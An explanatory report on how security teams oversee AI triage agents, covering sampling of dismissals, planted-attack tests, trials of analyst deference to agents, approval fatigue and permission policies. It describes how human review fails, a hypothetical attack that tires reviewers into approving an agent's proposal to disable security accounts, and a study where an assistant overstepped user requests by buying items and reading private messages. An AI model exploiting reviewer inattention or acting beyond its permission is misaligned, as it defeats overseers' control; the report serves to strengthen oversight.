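Reviewers can correct only the mistakes they see. At Hugging Face, the triage software detected the intrusion but paged nobody, so no one could act on it that weekend. An agent can escalate a harmless alert, dismiss a real attack alert, or take a wrong action such as isolating a healthy server. By default, reviewers see only the first kind of mistake, because an analyst opens every escalated alert, while dismissed alerts leave the queue. If the agent needs approval to act, an analyst can see a wrong action in advance. Otherwise, the analyst learns of it only if someone reports a problem, such as payroll being down.

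### The escalated alerts

In the earlier calculation for a queue with few attacks, the AIDA team of agents receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, and makes errors at its measured rates. It would send analysts 127 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 32 hours, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of four analysts.

Fifteen minutes per alert may be too short. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security staff in which a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. The 127 alerts would need 12 analysts at 45 minutes per alert and 20 at 75 minutes. An agent that has already gathered the evidence saves some of that time, and respondents who used AI reported an average cut of about a third. Kohgadai directs product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work. The research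 firm ViB ran the survey, and Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* confirms that a vendor commissioned it.

Many teams have far less time than this. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey sponsored by Crogl, another vendor, in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and had seven people to handle them. They investigated 37%, or about 229 alerts per person per day, which leaves roughly two minutes for each.

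### Finding an attack the agent dismissed

AIDA would dismiss the other 9,873 alerts each day. It would wrongly dismiss about 0.31 attack alerts a day, or roughly one in every 32,000 dismissals. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each dismissal would take more than 300 analysts.

Teams therefore check a sample. Suppose analysts read 100 randomly chosen dismissals a day, which takes 25 hours of work. On average they would find a missed attack once every 317 days, and by then the agent would have missed about 100. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that autonomous functions close more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service, and he recommends reviewing such decisions during the first 90 to 180 days. Checking 100 a day for 180 days would have only a 43% chance of including at least one missed attack.

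Random checks can still expose a bad agent. The single-pass agent in the same comparison would miss four attack alerts a day, and a sample of 100 would find one about every 25 days. A reviewer can also spot bad reasoning behind a correct verdict, such as a dismissal based on a search that returned nothing. Reviewers can also choose which dismissals to read. If half of the missed attacks fell among the 1% of dismissals that involved administrators' accounts, reading just those would find one about every six days.

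Planted attacks give a much better estimate of the agent's miss rate than random checks of its dismissals. For example, staff could have a test service account read a credential at night, as the payroll account did, and see whether the agent escalates the alert. An agent that misses 3.1% of attacks would miss about three in 100 tests, and from that result the team could estimate that the true rate is between 0.6% and 8.5%. With random checks, one analyst would need to review about 95,000 dismissals, or 12 years of work, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack.

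Planted attacks test only the techniques that staff thought to imitate, so an agent could pass every test and still miss a new technique. The tests also need realistic surroundings, since an agent might learn that accounts with certain names are harmless. Letting the alert run its full course also shows whether anybody gets paged.

### Trials of analysts with AI

Review also fails if the analyst opens an alert that the agents misjudged and accepts their verdict. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 practitioners, found that their central concern was over-reliance on language models.

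Early trials couldn't settle how justified that concern is, because they measured whether analysts worked faster and better with an AI assistant that was mostly right. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), a study done for Microsoft, tested the company's assistant on simulated attacks. Among 147 professionals, those with the assistant scored 7% higher on questions about the attacks and worked about 23% faster after an adjustment for accuracy. On the questions about how to respond, they were 26% slower and hardly more accurate. Their summaries contained more of the key facts, but the language model that graded them did not check for unsupported claims.

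A second group of 149 novices thought the assistant had saved them 38 minutes on average. The novices without it finished only five minutes later, partly because many of them gave up. People's estimates of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence.

The Cloud Security Alliance ran a similar trial with Dropzone AI, using the company's product. According to IT Brief UK, the organisers randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the product, and the company did not influence the content. The Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that participants with the product were 85% accurate in one scenario, compared with 63% for the others, and that they worked 45% faster in one scenario and 61% faster in the other. Afterwards, 94% of them viewed AI more positively. These results don't show whether participants would notice when the product was wrong.

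### What happens when the agent is wrong

Bono (2025) measured this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. He had 167 outside security analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and written reasons, and started with the emails it had called malicious. A second group judged the emails in the same order without knowing about the agent, and a control group judged them in random order with no AI.

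The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching a plausible explanation borrowed from a similar email. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly called harmless, while the control group missed 17% of them. But the agent's verdicts kept analysts from flagging harmless emails, as the table shows.

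| Who checks emails the agent called harmless | Malicious ones missed | Harmless ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 46% | 14% |
| Analysts without the agent | 17% | 35% |

The analysts had some reason to defer. Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queue. He also paid them for speed and accuracy. The best tenth got $85, and anyone outside the top 30% who made a good-faith effort got $35. Working analysts with long queues are under similar pressure.

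Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so no analyst reviews them. Bono argues that the trial supports this, because analysts mostly agree with the agent and review takes time. Analysts who read only the emails the agent had flagged found up to 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute, mostly because they had fewer emails to read. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdicts caught 54% of the mistakes, and without review none would have been caught. Bono also set out to check whether the share of malicious emails caught stays close to that of manual work, for example within three percentage points. With an agent that was right 80% of the time on malicious emails, he estimated that the share was four points lower than with manual work. That estimate was very uncertain, so the trial can't show that closing emails without review is as safe as manual work.

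On these figures, reviewers of a sample should probably reach their own verdict before seeing the agents'. They would find more mistakes that way but waste more time on false flags. If analysts did as well on alerts as on these emails, reviewing 100 dismissals a day without seeing the verdict would produce 35 false flags a day and find a missed attack once in 380 days. With the verdict visible, it would produce 14 false flags a day and find a missed attack once in nearly 590 days. Both methods waste time and rarely find a missed attack, which is another reason to plant attacks.

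Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. They confirmed 54% of the wrong ones, and the control group flagged 48% of the same emails, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, wrong escalations always reach a reviewer, and people in both groups misjudged about half of them. These emails were probably hard to judge, because the control group flagged only 35% of the ordinary harmless ones.

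### Explanations, confidence and time

Vendors often offer explanations as the remedy for misplaced trust. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of displaying an AI recommendation. Rajhans is a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Half of the 24 participants were analysts and half were graduate students. Each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

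| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The third display let people change the facts, for instance to see what the verdict would be if the address weren't on a list of known threats, and participants found it the most tiring. Rajhans warns that the sample is small. The study also had no group without explanations, and it gives one accuracy figure per display without separating right recommendations from wrong ones. A display could therefore have raised accuracy by making people agree more often with a model that was usually right.

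However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier work on automation, reports that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, though they help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For the payroll alert, a link to the ticket for the rescheduled backup would be easy to check, but it would be harder to check a fluent paragraph about normal backup behaviour, which is the kind of explanation that came with Bono's wrong verdicts. The paper also reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its answer.

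Few studies have measured how confidence displays affect what security analysts escalate, according to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026). Rajhans' participants took about 20 seconds per alert, so her results may not carry over to a 15-minute investigation, though they may better fit the seven people with two minutes per alert.

### Approving by habit

Catching an agent's wrong actions depends on a different kind of review, in which the agent proposes a step and a person accepts or refuses it. The largest test of this comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who worked with the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused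 about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published this to justify an automatic check that replaces most of the requests, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and a security analyst who knows that a payment server matters would probably be more careful. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, and an analyst who approves containment steps all day faces the same repetition.

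Unclear approval requests make human review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. "Apply isolation policy 14" would be just as uninformative to an analyst who doesn't know that policy 14 covers the payment server.

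Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security division, argues in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that human-in-the-loop oversight fails quickly because reviewers stop paying attention. Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers into approving. For example, an intruder could set off 50 alerts to which the agent proposes sensible responses, then one that leads it to propose disabling the security team's own accounts.

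A team can measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise for more complicated proposals. Planting two wrong proposals a day would give a team 100 results after 50 days. Reviewers who know that some proposals are wrong also have a reason to read each one. Sabri's DEF CON 34 poster, *Stop Pressing 1*, proposes having the reviewer type a prediction of what the agent is about to do before approving the action. That would be slow, so it suits rare, high-stakes actions better than routine ones.

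### Setting limits instead

Supporters of more autonomy argue that if people get so many approval requests that they stop reading them, the organisation should send fewer and have people decide beforehand what the agent may do. Slankamenac, the AI lead at Dariel, takes this view, and Anthropic's data offers some support. Users of its coding agent refused 3% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for a whole task. Some probably rejected a plan because they preferred a different approach, not because they had found a mistake, but they had evidently read it. The Singapore document also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but interrupt the agent more.

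The most direct test so far produced evidence against the reply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an independently funded study, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, one decided only the cases that a model referred to them, and one first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

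People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the unwanted ones, while people who had set rules blocked only 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so the rules weren't too loose, and most decisions came back to the people who had set them. Those people then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Perhaps they felt that the rules already protected them, though Yan's data can't confirm that. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time, because people also had to write them.

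The result is weaker evidence about security teams than it seems. The unwanted actions were mild, and nearly everybody approved a phone call to the airport. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Most importantly, the participants avoided deciding in advance, which engineers who build permission tiers have to do. Still, the 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions without anybody having to pay attention. Limits work if the people who set them commit to "never" for the dangerous actions, but a policy full of "ask" rules still depends on people paying attention.

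Limits also do little to prevent wrong dismissals unless they restrict which alerts an agent may close. A team could, for instance, forbid agents to close any alert about an administrator's account, but analysts would then need time to read the additional alerts.

### How teams oversee agents now

In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of the 250 respondents said their organisation used AI in its security operations centre. The figures on oversight cover only these respondents, about 100 people, so each could be off by up to ten percentage points.

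| How teams check verdicts (several answers possible) | Share |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every verdict before closure | 57% |
| Senior analysts check a sample | 40% |
| Tests on labelled data or simulated attacks | 32% |
| The vendor's accuracy figures | 19% |
| No formal process | 5% |

The 57% is plausible for small queues. The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, which would take 25 hours to review at 15 minutes each. At the survey's median of 45 minutes each, they would take 75 hours, a full day's work for more than nine analysts, and over a third of the centres had fewer than ten analysts. Many of these reviews must therefore be much shorter than an investigation, and some probably involve little more than reading the agent's summary. Bono's analysts could open the evidence behind each email, but those who saw the agent's verdict still missed 46% of the malicious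 emails that it had wrongly called harmless.

Of the teams, 13% gave AI read-only access and 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out. Another 30% let it take low-risk actions alone, and 13% let it take medium-risk ones as well. None gave it full autonomy.

A survey by Darktrace, another vendor, found less autonomy. Only 14% of respondents said AI could act independently, while 70% said it needed a person's approval. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap may not mean much. In Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, 18% of executives reported high autonomy, a larger share than among people in other roles, who may know better what the software is allowed to do.

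Only 30% of the teams in Kohgadai's survey said the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. Agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, since an agent that dismissed every alert would almost always agree with a good analyst. The 32% of teams that test with labelled data or simulated attacks are much more likely to learn what their agent misses.

### Losing the skill to review

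A reviewer has to know what a real attack looks like, and analysts learn that largely by triaging alerts. If agents take over triage, new analysts get less practice, and experienced ones may fall out of practice. Rapid7 (2026), a vendor promoting a report by the analyst firm Omdia, lists eroding analyst skills among the risks of AI in security operations. Slankamenac told IT-Online that he doesn't expect smaller teams, because without experienced people nobody can judge what the agent is doing.

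None of the trials described here followed analysts long enough to measure a loss of skill, so the evidence is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding from office work that fluent AI help made people feel they understood a great deal while they learned the least. Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors. He thinks this is because juniors sort reported emails every day, which would mean recent practice matters more than years in the job.

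Of Kohgadai's respondents, 57% think AI will change roles but not the number of staff, and 9% expect to hire more. The freed hours are meant for threat hunting and writing detection rules, which would exercise some of the same skills as triage. This suits people who are already good at triage, but it leaves open how new analysts will become good at it.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who worked inside a security centre and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. They used it on their own tickets first, then offered it for four months to analysts whom managers considered experienced. The analysts chose whether to use it and made every final decision. Limiting it to experienced staff keeps beginners from relying on it too early, but the centre gives up the speed of an agent that closes alerts itself.

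A centre that lets agents close alerts could test whether its analysts catch fewer attacks over time by having each one work a few hours a week without the agents, on a queue that includes planted attacks. The tests would have to start before the agents take over, to provide a baseline.
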